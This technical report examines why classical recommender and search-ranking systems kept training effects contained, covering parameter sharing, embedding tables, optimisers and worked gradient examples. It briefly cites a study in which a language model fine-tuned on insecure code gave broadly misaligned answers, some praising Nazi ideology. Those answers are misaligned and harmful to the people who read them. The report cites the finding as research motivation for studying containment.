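# Separate parameters in classical recommender and search-ranking systems, and how much they explain containment

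## What a ranking stack is, and three meanings of containment

A recommender system is a program that chooses which few items, out of a very large stock, a particular person will see. The items may be posts in a feed, products in a shop or videos on a home page. A search-ranking system does the same job but also uses a typed query. In the earliest recommenders, experts sorted products into categories and users chose the categories they liked. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) traces the field from there to collaborative filtering, which works from what people have rated or clicked, and then to neural networks, which the field adopted late.

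A surface is any place in a product where ranked items appear, and a large product has many. Instagram ranks the feed, Stories and Reels, as well as the comments under a post, the notifications that count as important and the names it suggests when someone tags a photo. Meta (2025) counted more than 1,000 machine-learning models behind these surfaces. The number is so high because each surface has several layers of models, and engineers test variants at every layer.

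Before foundation models (very large networks that a company trains once and then adapts to many jobs), retraining one model in such a fleet generally could not change the weights of another. Optimising one surface also did not visibly change behaviour elsewhere. The question is how much of that came from the engineering and how much from the objective, the quantity that a model is trained to predict or increase.

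### One request through a stack

A ranking stack is the chain of models and rules that finds candidates for a surface, scores them and puts them in order. Instagram's Explore page, where people go to discover new things, has a fairly typical stack, which Meta has described step by step.

When someone opens Instagram's Explore page, billions of posts are eligible, far too many to score while the page loads. The stack therefore begins with retrieval, in which several sources run in parallel and each selects a few hundred posts. Some sources are simple rules, such as taking whatever is trending. Others use a pair of neural networks called two towers. One tower turns facts about the user into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a post. Training moves a user's vector closer to the vectors of posts that the user liked or clicked. Because the post tower uses no information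 about the user, Instagram can compute the post vectors ahead of time, once a day, and only has to find the nearest ones when a request arrives. However, a two-tower model cannot use facts about this user and this post together, which are usually the most informative.

Early ranking comes next. A light model, again with two towers, orders the thousands of candidates and keeps the best 100. Late ranking puts those 100 through a much heavier model, which does use the joint facts and which predicts several actions at once: the chance that the user will click, will like the post, will ask to see less of the same. A formula then merges the predictions into one score:

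score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ − *w*₃*p*₃

*p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the predicted chances of a click, a like and a "see less", and each *w* is a weight that sets how much that action counts. The real formula has more terms of the same kind. As an example with invented numbers, let the three weights be 1, 5 and 10. Post A has a 30% chance of a click, 2% of a like and 1% of a "see less", so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30. Post B has 15%, 6% and 0.2%, so it scores 0.15 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.43 and ranks above A. If the weight on likes drops from 5 to 1, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.19, so A ranks first without any model being retrained. Engineers tune these weights by experiment, outside the models. A last step applies rules, such as removing posts that may be harmful or breaking up a run of posts by the same author.

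Twitter published a similar account of its For You feed in 2023. Retrieval cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500, and a network of about 48 million parameters then estimated ten probabilities for each post, one per kind of engagement. The system then filtered the posts and mixed in adverts and suggestions of whom to follow. The whole process ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it a standard engagement-prediction design like those most major platforms use. He pointed out that the released code omitted the weights, which Twitter had to publish separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. The service, now called X, has kept this design, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists 13 predicted engagements and 30 adjustable weights in its code.

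Search engines work similarly. *Covidex* (2020) describes ranking in stages as the most common design for modern search engines and lists Microsoft's Bing and the Chinese retailer Alibaba among its known users. *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System* (2023) describes the stages in Taobao Search, a shopping service with billions of items. A matching stage passes hundreds of thousands of candidates to a "pre-ranking" model, which sends the top few thousand to the final ranker.

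### The model that predicts a click

Most of the scoring in these stacks uses one kind of model, which in its simplest version predicts the probability of a click. Naumov and colleagues' design, from Facebook, is one example. Each user and each item has an ID, often an arbitrary number, such as 48,213, that contains no information about the user or item. For each kind of ID, the model has an embedding table with one learned row of numbers per ID. Looking up ID *i* means multiplying the table *W* by a vector that has a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else, which gives row *i*. The model compares the retrieved rows in pairs and feeds the results through dense layers, the ordinary neural-network weights that take part in every prediction. A final function, the sigmoid, converts the output to a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability.

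The tables make up nearly all of such a model. *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) reports that they account for more than 99% of the size of Facebook's recommendation models, many of which take up terabytes. Each training step changes the dense layers but only those table rows whose IDs occur in its batch of examples (a sparse update).

Google's model for search adverts has the same basic structure, though Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Factory Floor* that its most important inputs are fragments of the words in the query and the advert. In their example, for the search "yarn for sale", the model might put the chance of a click at 15.3% for one yarn shop's advert and 10.4% for another's. Both probabilities have to be accurate, not just in the right order, because Google uses them in the auction that sets what advertisers pay and in deciding whether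 to show any advert.

Training makes the figures right by means of log loss, also called logistic loss. If *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, the loss on one example is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

At *p* = 0.153, the loss is 1.88 for a click and 0.17 for a non-click. If people click on a share *q* of showings, the average loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the forecast *p* equals the actual click rate *q*. The loss contains no term for getting more clicks. That becomes an aim only afterwards, when the stack sorts by the forecast.

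The training examples come from constantly growing logs of what users saw and did. Google's model, which has billions of weights and more than a hundred billion training examples, trains on each example once, in chronological order, and continues as new ones arrive. Instagram can retrain its Explore rankers every hour. In 2023, Twitter trained its main ranker continuously but had not trained the model that ranked posts from followed accounts in several years. Models in one stack can be trained on such different schedules only because they are separate objects.

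Two measures recur in this report. Click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, where an impression is one showing. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of 5 clicks in 100 impressions, which is a rate of 5%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.0 and guessing has 0.5, according to Google's course page *Classification*. Suppose a model scores two posts that the user clicked at 0.30 and 0.10, and two that the user ignored at 0.20 and 0.05. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Halving all four scores leaves the AUC at 0.75, although the model now forecasts half as many clicks. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, Meta also tracks calibration, the predicted click-through rate divided by the observed one, which should be close to 1.

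This classical design is changing. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring*, a 2025 Google paper, still describes ads models as an embedding layer with dense layers on top, but adds that newer ones use transformers, the architecture of language models. Meta (2025) says that it trained its ads model GEM at the scale of a large language model, and that GEM has increased ad conversions on Instagram and Facebook.

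### What stays the same when one model changes

Containment means that training on one surface or task has no effects outside it. The term is ambiguous because "effects" can mean changes to weights, to outputs or to the world. Suppose engineers retrain the heavy ranker behind Explore.

The first meaning of containment concerns weights. Instagram has a separate model for the row of Stories at the top of the app, a type listed in Meta's internal register as ig_stories_tray_mtml. If this model shares no table or layer with the Explore model, its stored weights are identical before and after the Explore run, and anyone with both files can check this.

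Containment of outputs means that the Stories model still gives the same predictions for the same inputs. An engineer can test this by replaying a recorded request and checking whether the probabilities match. Unchanged weights guarantee that they will, provided the model receives exactly the same numbers. Outputs can also stay the same when weights change. If two models share a table, training one might alter a thousand rows, none of which the replayed request looks up. The guarantee lasts only until someone retrains the Stories model, because a change in one model can affect another through its training data. For example, Meta trains Explore's early ranker to predict which posts the late ranker will place at the top, so tonight's change will reach the early ranker through its training labels at its next retrain, even though the two share no weights.

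A change to one ranker can also affect other surfaces by changing what users do. If the new ranker is better at finding golf videos, a golfer might spend another quarter of an hour a day on Explore, follow six new accounts there and look at fewer Stories. Stories would lose some of its audience even though its model's weights and outputs had not changed. Such effects are hard to infer by inspecting a model. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times the reach, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm that the code does not reveal.

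The claim that nothing *visibly* changed elsewhere is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it depends on who was looking and with what tools. Meta concedes that for a time it had no consistent definition of prediction quality across Instagram's models, and that teams found previously unnoticed faults in their models after it introduced a common measure. Those faults were not necessarily spillovers, meaning changes outside the surface that engineers trained, but a company that missed them could also have missed a small spillover.

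### Where the term "parameter isolation" comes from

Parameter isolation is an arrangement in which training for one surface or task cannot change the parameters that another one uses. The term belongs to continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another and tend to lose the old ones, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Rahaf Aljundi's thesis, *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), and *A continual learning survey* (2019), by De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, both use it for one of three families of remedies. Replay methods mix old examples into the new training. Regularisation methods penalise changes that would damage what the network already knows. Parameter isolation gives each task its own parameters, whether by growing a new branch and freezing the old ones, masking off part of a fixed network, or keeping a whole copy of the model for each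 task. *FETCH* (2024) calls this scheme widely adopted, but *LibContinual* (2025) sorts the field into five families, one of them called "architecture-based" and none called "parameter isolation".

Ranking stacks resemble the last of those options, a model per task, but their builders separated the models for other reasons. A heavy model cannot score billions of posts in a second, so a light one has to filter them first. Teams own different surfaces and want to run experiments without waiting for one another. Protection from interference was mostly a by-product. De Lange and colleagues note that isolation methods typically need an oracle to identify the current task so that the right parameters switch on, but in a ranking stack the page the user has opened, such as Explore or search, already identifies the task.

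### Four candidate explanations

This is topical because language models can behave quite differently. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, gave misaligned responses to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before. Some of these responses praised Nazi ideology. Researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in many other models, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) still lists its cause as an open question.

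Ranking stacks differ from a language model in at least four ways that could explain the contrast, and the classical systems had all four at once.

Separate parameters are the obvious candidate explanation for containment. If the Stories model shares no weights with the Explore model, training one does not directly change the other. If this explanation is right, a company that merged its models would lose containment.

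Opaque IDs might explain some of the containment, even inside a single model. Training stores information about item 48,213 in that item's row, and nothing in the number links it to items with similar content. A language model, by contrast, processes the same words in a coding task and in a question about ethics. Semantic IDs bring back some of that overlap because they are short codes computed from each item's content, so similar items share parts of their codes.

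Narrow outputs could make containment look better than it is. A click model outputs only a probability, so the worst its training can make it do is rank items badly. A slightly bad ranking on another surface is easier to overlook than text praising Nazis.

The remaining possible explanation is the objective. Learning to predict clicks may produce little that would carry over to other surfaces, in which case a single model shared by every surface would have shown just as little spillover. A more worrying possibility is that the effects do carry over, but nobody noticed because the neighbouring surfaces were also optimised for engagement, so extra clicks there would have looked like an improvement.

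## List which models share parameters

Models described as "separate" can share nothing, or they can be two outputs of one network. Anyone who credits containment to separate parameters therefore needs a list of what each model shares with the others.

The inventory works best with one entry for each quantity predicted on each surface, such as the chance that a user will like a post in the Stories row, because one model often predicts several quantities. Each entry lists the stored weights that produce the quantity, the embedding tables used with those weights, the numbers supplied by other models or formulas, and the source of the training labels. An engineer can fill in an entry by tracing a recorded request backwards from the final order to the scores behind it, then to the model file that produced each score, and then to that file's inputs. An input computed by another model gets its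 own entry. Comparing tables by storage location is safest, since two teams may use different names for the same table.

An exclusive parameter contributes to the outputs of only one surface or only one task. A layer that helps predict both likes and comments in the Stories row is exclusive to that surface but not to either task, so the inventory needs separate columns for surface and task.

### Instagram's thousand models

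The number of models a company runs is a poor guide to how finely it has divided its parameters. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) attributes the size of Instagram's fleet to surfaces, funnel stages and experiments, which multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, 15 surfaces with three stages each and 23 versions of every model would make 1,035 models, of which 45 would do distinct jobs and 990 would be variants under test. Meta does not publish the real split. According to the abstract of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, Instagram had roughly ten GPU models at the start of 2023. That figure leaves out models on other hardware, so it isn't directly comparable with the later thousand, but a fleet that grows this fast is probably not adding surfaces at the same rate.

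The names are more informative. In *ig_stories_tray_mtml*, "ig" is the app, Instagram, "stories" is the product, and "tray" is the location, the main row of Stories. "Mtml" stands for multi-task, multi-label, meaning one model predicts several actions. Meta describes this type as common in late-stage ranking. In a typical model of this type, all the predictions share the tables and lower layers, and each has a few layers of its own at the top.

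Systems therefore often no longer used a separate model for each task within a surface. Twitter's main ranker, for example, predicted ten types of engagement with one model. Different surfaces and stages still had separate models, while the tasks inside a late ranker shared most of their learned parameters.

Meta's test of a model's health takes this into account by tracking calibration and normalised entropy for each predicted action. Normalised entropy is the model's average log loss divided by the loss from always forecasting the average click rate. If users click on 5% of showings, a constant forecast of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.199, so a model with a loss of 0.159 has a normalised entropy of 0.80. A value of 1 means the model does no better than the constant forecast. Meta counts a model as stable only if all its predictions stay within their healthy ranges, so if its predictions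 of follows fall outside their range, the whole model counts as unstable even when its predictions of likes are fine. Because the predictions share one model, an engineer who restores yesterday's version reverts all of them.

Meta built a registry of its production models. Before that, each product team kept its own list, if it kept one at all, and an on-call engineer had to ask a model's owner what the model did and how much it mattered. The registry records each model's type, its importance on the same five-tier scale that Meta uses for its other services, the IDs of baseline and holdout models, and the thresholds for the health test. These fields are useful for handling faults, but none that Meta describes would show whether the Stories ranker and the Explore ranker read the same table of users.

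### Google's signals

The most detailed public description of Google's ranking comes from an antitrust case. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) are partly redacted court exhibits. The Department's exhibit list, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025), labels both as interview notes, so the wording is a note-taker's. Google's lawyers took part in both calls. The court was considering whether to make Google disclose search data, and the notes repeatedly discuss how easily a rival could copy Google's signals, so Google had a motive to stress the skilled labour behind them. Still, the two accounts are specific about how the system works and agree on most of it.

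According to Nayak, Google uses more than 100 raw signals, which are numbers about a page or about its match with the query. The system combines them into a smaller set of top-level signals, and those into a final score. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

*T* = *a*₁ log *r*₁ + *a*₂ log *r*₂ + …

Each *r* is a raw signal and each *a* is its weight. Because the terms are added together, an engineer can see why one page beat another. In an invented example with base-2 logarithms, two raw signals have weights 2 and 1. Page A has signals of 4 and 2, so its total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Page B has signals of 2 and 4, so its total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Compared with B, A gains two points on the first signal and loses one on the second. During the call, Nayak opened an internal debugging window that shows a similar breakdown for a real search, with a score for each of the ten main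 results on each top-level signal.

Kim said that engineers "hand-crafted" almost every signal, but for most signals this means running a regression on data such as page content, clicks and human raters' labels. An engineer picks the midpoint of a curve by eye only in the extreme case. Google's traditional signals therefore have fitted parameters, but an engineer can plot each curve and adjust it without changing the rest.

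Navboost is a lookup table, not a neural network. It counts how often users click a given page for a given query, split by location and device type, over the last 13 months. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System* quotes former Google engineer Eric Lehman calling it "just a big table". An inventory limited to learned weights would omit Navboost, even though new clicks update it and it affects the search results.

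Google's three named exceptions are RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed, learned models that produce signals for the ranking system. Kim listed the first two, and Nayak described RankEmbed as one of the main signals trained with language models. RankEmbed turns the query and the page into vectors and compares them, much as Instagram's two towers do. Google trained it on a sample from one month of searches. It is very fast but can do poorly on rare queries. DeepRank uses BERT, a Google language model. Google's engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the traditional signals with the predicted ones gave better results.

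Search features such as knowledge panels "all have their own ranking", according to the Department's notes on Kim, but information still passes between them. The Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people and things, has its own team and its own place on the page. When someone asks how tall Barack Obama's wife is, it also supplies her name to the ordinary web search. A correction to the database could therefore change the web results without changing any weights in the web ranker. Google's page-quality score, Q*, is another common input. A page's score is largely the same for every query, so a change to Q* affects searches on unrelated subjects.

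Different Google products may share RankEmbed. Nayak offered FastSearch, another Google system, as proof of RankEmbed's quality, and Google uses FastSearch to find web pages for its Gemini app and for Vertex AI, its cloud service. If FastSearch and Search use the same RankEmbed weights, retraining them would also change which pages FastSearch supplies to the Gemini chatbot before it answers.

### Two opinions on learned rankers

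Kim's reason for hand-crafting was that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He said Microsoft, by contrast, builds very complex systems with machine learning, so its engineers struggle to know where to look when something fails. He added that deep learning had made this worse.

Microsoft's own accounts confirm that Bing learned more of its ranking. Chris Burges of Microsoft Research recalls in *Machine Learning for Industry* that researchers and the web search team set out together in 2004 to make search results more relevant. Their system did so and was also much easier to experiment with.

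The old system needed several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranker. RankNet, a small neural network, took about an hour on one machine. Its successors, which used boosted decision trees that add up the outputs of many small trees, trained even faster. Burges writes that Bing computed several thousand features for each candidate page, and the trained model turned them into a single score. Microsoft's *RankNet*, a later retrospective by Burges, concludes that fast training mattered more than the choice of algorithm because it allowed more experiments and larger datasets. Neither article discusses how hard the rankers were to repair, so that part of the contrast relies on a competitor's opinion.

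Bing later shared one model across all regions and languages. Microsoft's *Make Every feature Binary* describes this model, which the company introduced in 2021 to work alongside its language models. It has 9 billion features, each stored as 15 numbers, for a total of 135 billion parameters, plus two dense layers on top. The model runs on every Bing search, and Microsoft retrains it daily on the latest day's clicks, so clicks in one country update the model that ranks pages in all the others. Microsoft reports that the click-through rate on the top results rose almost 2%, but only for Bing as a whole, so the rate could have fallen in some markets.

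### Why engineers kept models apart

Engineers kept models' parameters separate before the thousand-model fleet, and gave up some of that separation when it took too much memory. Google's 2013 paper *Ad Click Prediction*, by McMahan, Holt and colleagues, describes a system in which engineers tested many similar models. Slides from Google's conference talk (2013) show four such models training separately, each with its own stored coefficients, which uses a lot of memory. According to shagunsodhani's notes on the paper, Google therefore used a "single value structure" to evaluate large sets of variants that differed in only a few features. The variants shared stored values instead of each keeping a full set. This suggests the engineers didn't regard separate coefficients as a safeguard.

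Meta still refers readers to Facebook's 2014 paper on the same problem, *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, for its choice of calibration and normalised entropy. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described separate deep networks for finding candidate videos and ranking them. They presented this as the classic two-stage division of information retrieval, so YouTube took its boundary between stages from older search systems.

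The recorded reasons for separation are practical. The systems need to be fast, and surfaces differ in their data and in the actions that matter. At Instagram, each team has its own quota of computing capacity, so teams can launch models in parallel. An engineer there can also end a faulty experiment by sending its traffic back to the main model. Google wanted signals it could debug.

None of these accounts gives preventing behavioural spread as a reason. The closest reasons are Google's wish to find faults and Instagram's ability to switch off an experiment, and both concern the component that failed, not its neighbours. Engineers who had kept their surfaces apart from the start would have had little chance to see spillover through shared weights, and so no reason to write about preventing it. The omission is therefore weak evidence that spillover was never much of a danger with this kind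 of objective. The history shows that containment was not the purpose of the design, but it can't show whether the design produced it.

### Shared methods, separate weights

Meta has since tested how much of the variety between its models was useful. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) compared independently tuned models for ranking adverts with models built from six standard templates. A template fixes the architecture, the method of choosing features and the training set-up. Each model still has its own data, the event it predicts and its limits on serving time.

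Before a new technique enters a template, engineers test it on representative models from different surfaces, including feed and search. They accept it if the weighted average improvement in normalised entropy is at least 0.05% and no more than 10% of the models get significantly worse. Over five half-year cycles, Meta applied templates to 63.6% of the models in the fleet. Normalised entropy improved by an average of 0.77% among launched models, and the main business metric rose by a cumulative 1.52%. These figures leave out results that were not statistically significant and the 4.4% of models that trained poorly on a template. Counting that 4.4% as zero improvement lowers the average entropy improvement to 0.74%.

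The engineers also reported spending 92% less time per model. Deployment records show ten model iterations per engineer in each cycle, compared with two in the control group, which alone would imply a saving of 80%.

Models built from the templates share methods but evidently keep their own weights. Liu and colleagues rule out merging the fleet into one model because the models have different time limits, run on different chips and fall under different rules on where data may be stored. They do not list spillover among their objections. Separate weights do not stop a poor technique from spreading through a template, because once accepted it reaches every model that adopts the new version. A technique can be accepted even if it makes up to a tenth of the test models worse.

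The study also found settings that worked across the fleet for all but 11% of candidate techniques, which suggests that predicting responses on one surface is much like predicting them on another. That would fit the view that these prediction objectives leave little room for surprising spillover, but the support is weak because the engineers measured forecast accuracy, not how the models affected one another's surfaces.

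### A worked inventory

The simplest way for an inventory to fail is to omit a model. Instagram's teams once kept separate lists of models or no list at all, and short-lived experiments are especially easy to overlook. Another team may also be using a model's output without telling the model's owners.

A complete list of weights can still miss shared inputs. It would show Explore's early and late rankers as unconnected, although the early ranker is trained on labels from the late one. It would also omit Google's quality score and Navboost, as well as any embedding that one team computes and several others read. Two models that start from the same pretrained network share parameters if both read one stored version, but not once each has its own copy.

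The table below applies the method to systems described so far. For Explore, it draws on Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). "Not public" marks details missing from the companies' accounts. These gaps matter most in the Instagram rows, where the accounts show that the surfaces have separate models but not whether those models share embedding tables, which usually contain almost all of a model's parameters.

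| Surface and stage | Predicted quantity or signal | Weights or table | Shared between tasks? | Shared beyond the surface? | Inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram Stories tray, late ranking | Several user actions | One multi-task network | Yes | Not public | Not public |
| Instagram Explore, retrieval | Match between user and post | Two-tower network | Not public | Not public | Post vectors, computed daily |
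| Instagram Explore, early ranking | Which posts the late ranker will favour | Two-tower network | Not public | Not public | Late ranker's choices, as training labels |
| Instagram Explore, late ranking | Click, like, "see less" and others | One multi-task network | Yes | Not public | Candidates from early ranking |
| Google web results | Page quality (Q*) | Largely fixed score | Yes, across most queries | Not public | PageRank, among others |
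| Google web results | Past clicks (Navboost) | Table of counts | Not public | Not public | 13 months of clicks |
| Google web results | Match between query and page (RankEmbed) | Query and page encoders | Not public | Possibly, through FastSearch | Sample of one month's searches |
| Bing web results | Chance of a click | Table of 135 billion parameters, plus two dense layers | One task | Not public; serves all regions and languages | Three years of search logs, plus daily updates |

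## Calculate what one retrain changes

An inventory lists the weights each model uses, but not how far a retrain moves them or which predictions change as a result. For one training step on a click model, we can calculate both from the loss formula.

### Why a step leaves most rows alone

A training step takes a batch of logged examples and adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter rises. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest method, the rule for a parameter *θ* is

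*θ* ← *θ* − *ηg*

where *g* is the gradient and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the gradient is zero, the parameter stays where it is.

A click model first computes a logit, *z*, which can be any number, and the sigmoid turns it into the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For log loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to *z* is simply *p* − *y*, the forecast minus the outcome. By the chain rule, the gradient of *e*ᵢ, the table row for ID *i*, is

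Σ (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ) ∂*z*ₙ/∂*e*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the examples *n* that contain ID *i*. The other examples drop out because their logits do not depend on that row. If ID *i* is absent from the whole batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero, which is why updates to the tables are sparse.

The gradient of a dense weight has the same form, but it sums over every example in the batch. If an obscure video appears once in a batch of 10,000, the gradient of its row has one term, while the gradient of each dense weight has 10,000.

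### One click, worked by hand

The smallest useful model has rows of one number each:

*z* = *a*·*u*·*v* + *b*

Here *u* is the user's row, *v* is the item's row, and *a* and *b* are dense weights. Let *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 and every row equal 1. Every user then has a logit of 0.5 for every item, which gives a predicted click probability of 0.622. User 1 clicks item 1, and the model trains on that single example with a learning rate of 0.1. The error, *p* − *y*, is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378.

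| Parameter | Derivative of the logit | Gradient | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *uv* = 1 | −0.378 | 0.5 | 0.538 |
| *b* | 1 | −0.378 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Row of user 1 | *av* = 0.5 | −0.189 | 1 | 1.019 |
| Row of item 1 | *au* = 0.5 | −0.189 | 1 | 1.019 |
| Rows of user 2 and item 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The logit for user 1 and item 1 rises to about 0.596, which raises the forecast from 0.622 to 0.645. User 2 and item 2 were not in the example, so their rows did not change. Their forecast still rises from 0.622 to 0.640, because it also uses *a* and *b*. That is nearly four-fifths of the trained pair's increase. If the engineer had frozen *a* and *b*, the trained pair's forecast would have risen only to 0.627, and the other pair's would have stayed at 0.622.

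Suppose a second surface has the same kind of model, with its own *a*, *b* and tables. None of these parameters appears in the loss for user 1's click, so their gradients are all zero and every forecast on the second surface stays at 0.622.

A general formula covers all these cases. If *z* is the logit of the trained example and *z*′ is any other logit, then for a small step

change in *z*′ ≈ *η*(*y* − *p*) Σ (∂*z*/∂*θ*ₖ)(∂*z*′/∂*θ*ₖ)

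where the sum runs over all parameters *θ*ₖ. A parameter adds to the sum only if both predictions use it. For the trained pair, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. For user 2 and item 2 it is 1 + 1 = 2, which is where the four-fifths comes from. For the second surface it is 0.

A parameter is therefore exclusive to a surface if every prediction made on any other surface has zero derivative with respect to it. Training that changes only parameters exclusive to one surface leaves the outputs of all other surfaces unchanged. The same test works for tasks.

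How far an update spreads depends on which forecasts use the changed parameters, not on how many parameters change. With a million users and a million items, the small model would have 2,000,002 parameters, and one click would change four of them. Two of the four are *a* and *b*, which every forecast uses, so the click would still alter the forecasts for all trillion pairs. Conversely, an engineer could retrain every parameter on the first surface without changing any forecast on the second, provided the two surfaces share no parameters.

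The example exaggerates how much passes through the dense weights, because it trains on a single click. In a larger batch, the errors partly cancel. If people click on 62.2% of the showings in a batch, the errors add up to zero and *a* and *b* do not move, but the rows of keen users still rise and the rows of indifferent ones still fall. A well-calibrated model should therefore put much of what it learns about individuals into their rows. When something shifts everyone's behaviour at once, such as a new page layout that doubles the number of clicks, the errors stop cancelling and the dense weights move, which changes every prediction that uses them.

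### Optimisers that move absent rows

Only plain gradient descent guarantees that a row with a zero gradient stays unchanged. Most production systems use more elaborate optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates, and two common additions to plain gradient descent can change rows whose IDs are absent.

Momentum makes each change depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The optimiser keeps a running quantity *m* for each parameter, updates it by *m* ← *βm* + *g*, and then moves the parameter by −*ηm*. With *β* = 0.9, a row that receives one gradient moves by −*ηg* at that step, −0.9*ηg* at the next and −0.81*ηg* at the one after, even if its ID never returns. Over many steps, these movements add up to almost ten times the first one. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. According to the notes in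 TensorFlow's code for Adam, it applies momentum even to rows that the model did not look up for the current batch.

Weight decay, which engineers use to stop weights growing too large, pulls every parameter towards zero:

*θ* ← (1 − *ηλ*)*θ* − *ηg*

The constant *λ* sets the strength of the pull. When *g* is zero, the first term still shrinks the row. With *η* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.001, a row loses 0.01% of its length at each step, and after 10,000 steps without appearing in an example it has lost 63%. Weight decay over a whole table breaks locality more thoroughly than momentum does, because it moves every nonzero row, while momentum can move only rows that earlier examples have pushed.

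Sparse versions of these optimisers make updates local again. SparseAdam, from the machine-learning library PyTorch, changes the running averages and the parameters only where the gradient is not zero. For the gradient [0, 5, 0, 0, 9], it updates only the second and fifth entries. The settings listed for *SparseAdam* include the learning rate and the momentum constants but no weight decay.

However, when a row is skipped, its running averages don't decay during the batches that lack its ID. PyTorch's *Smart Decay for Adam*, a change to the library's code, counts the batches each row has missed and applies the overdue decay when the row returns. If a row returns after missing 20 batches, its gradient average should first shrink by a factor of 0.9²⁰, to about 12% of its old value. The stated reason for the delay is to avoid touching every parameter at every step, so here too locality comes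 from saving computation.

When two surfaces have separate tables, the choice of optimiser doesn't affect whether retraining one changes the other, because each model's optimiser updates only its own rows. When they share a table, the choice could matter a great deal. For example, weight decay during training on Instagram's Explore page would shrink the rows of people who only use Stories. An inventory should therefore record the optimiser for every shared table.

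### From one step to a long retrain

A retrain consists of many steps, and each batch brings in different IDs. Eisenman and colleagues measured the accumulated effect in one of Facebook's largest recommendation models, which is almost entirely tables. Training modified about 26% of the model in each 30-minute interval, and 52% over the first 11 billion records. An ordinary neural network changes all its weights at every step. The Facebook percentages are probably slightly too high, because the system counts every row the model looks up as modified, and a few of those rows do not change.

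How quickly a row changes depends on how often its ID appears. Suppose an ID makes up a share *p* of all records (here *p* is a share, not a forecast). One record misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent records all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that training has reached its row is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Facebook gives 500,000 records a second as an example of its training speed. At that rate, training covers 900 million records in half an hour and 11 billion in about six hours. The table below shows the chance that training has reached a given row by each point, using an illustrative batch size.

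| The ID's share of records | One batch of 10,000 | 900 million records | 11 billion records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 9% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001% | 0.9% | 10% |

Training updates popular IDs almost immediately, while rare ones can take days, so the modified share of the model rises quickly and then levels off. The Facebook figures fit this pattern. If each half-hour of training had modified a new random 26% of the model, about 97% would have been modified after six hours. The actual figure was 52%, which suggests that training mostly updated the same popular rows again.

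Those are also the rows the next requests are most likely to use. *CPR* (Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues, 2020), another Facebook study, found that frequently used rows also receive larger updates. The 48% of the model's stored parameters that training had not changed therefore probably account for far less than 48% of predictions.

Other companies report very different rates. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that training updates 3.08% of parameters an hour in Tencent's production systems. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10% in ten minutes at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports 58% in ten minutes for a large model at Meta. Eisenman and colleagues had expected the share to keep shrinking as models grew, but Meta's later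 figure shows that this did not happen everywhere. The models differ in table size and traffic, so the rate for one does not reliably predict the rate for another.

Many of the touched rows barely change. Between full updates, Meta's QuickUpdate system sends its servers only the rows whose gradient history has changed most since the last transfer, along with the full dense layers. When Matam and colleagues sent only 10% of rows each time, the model's normalised entropy stayed within 0.005% of a fully updated model's for ten hours. Evidently, most of the changes to the other rows had little effect on average accuracy, although errors could have been larger for some users.

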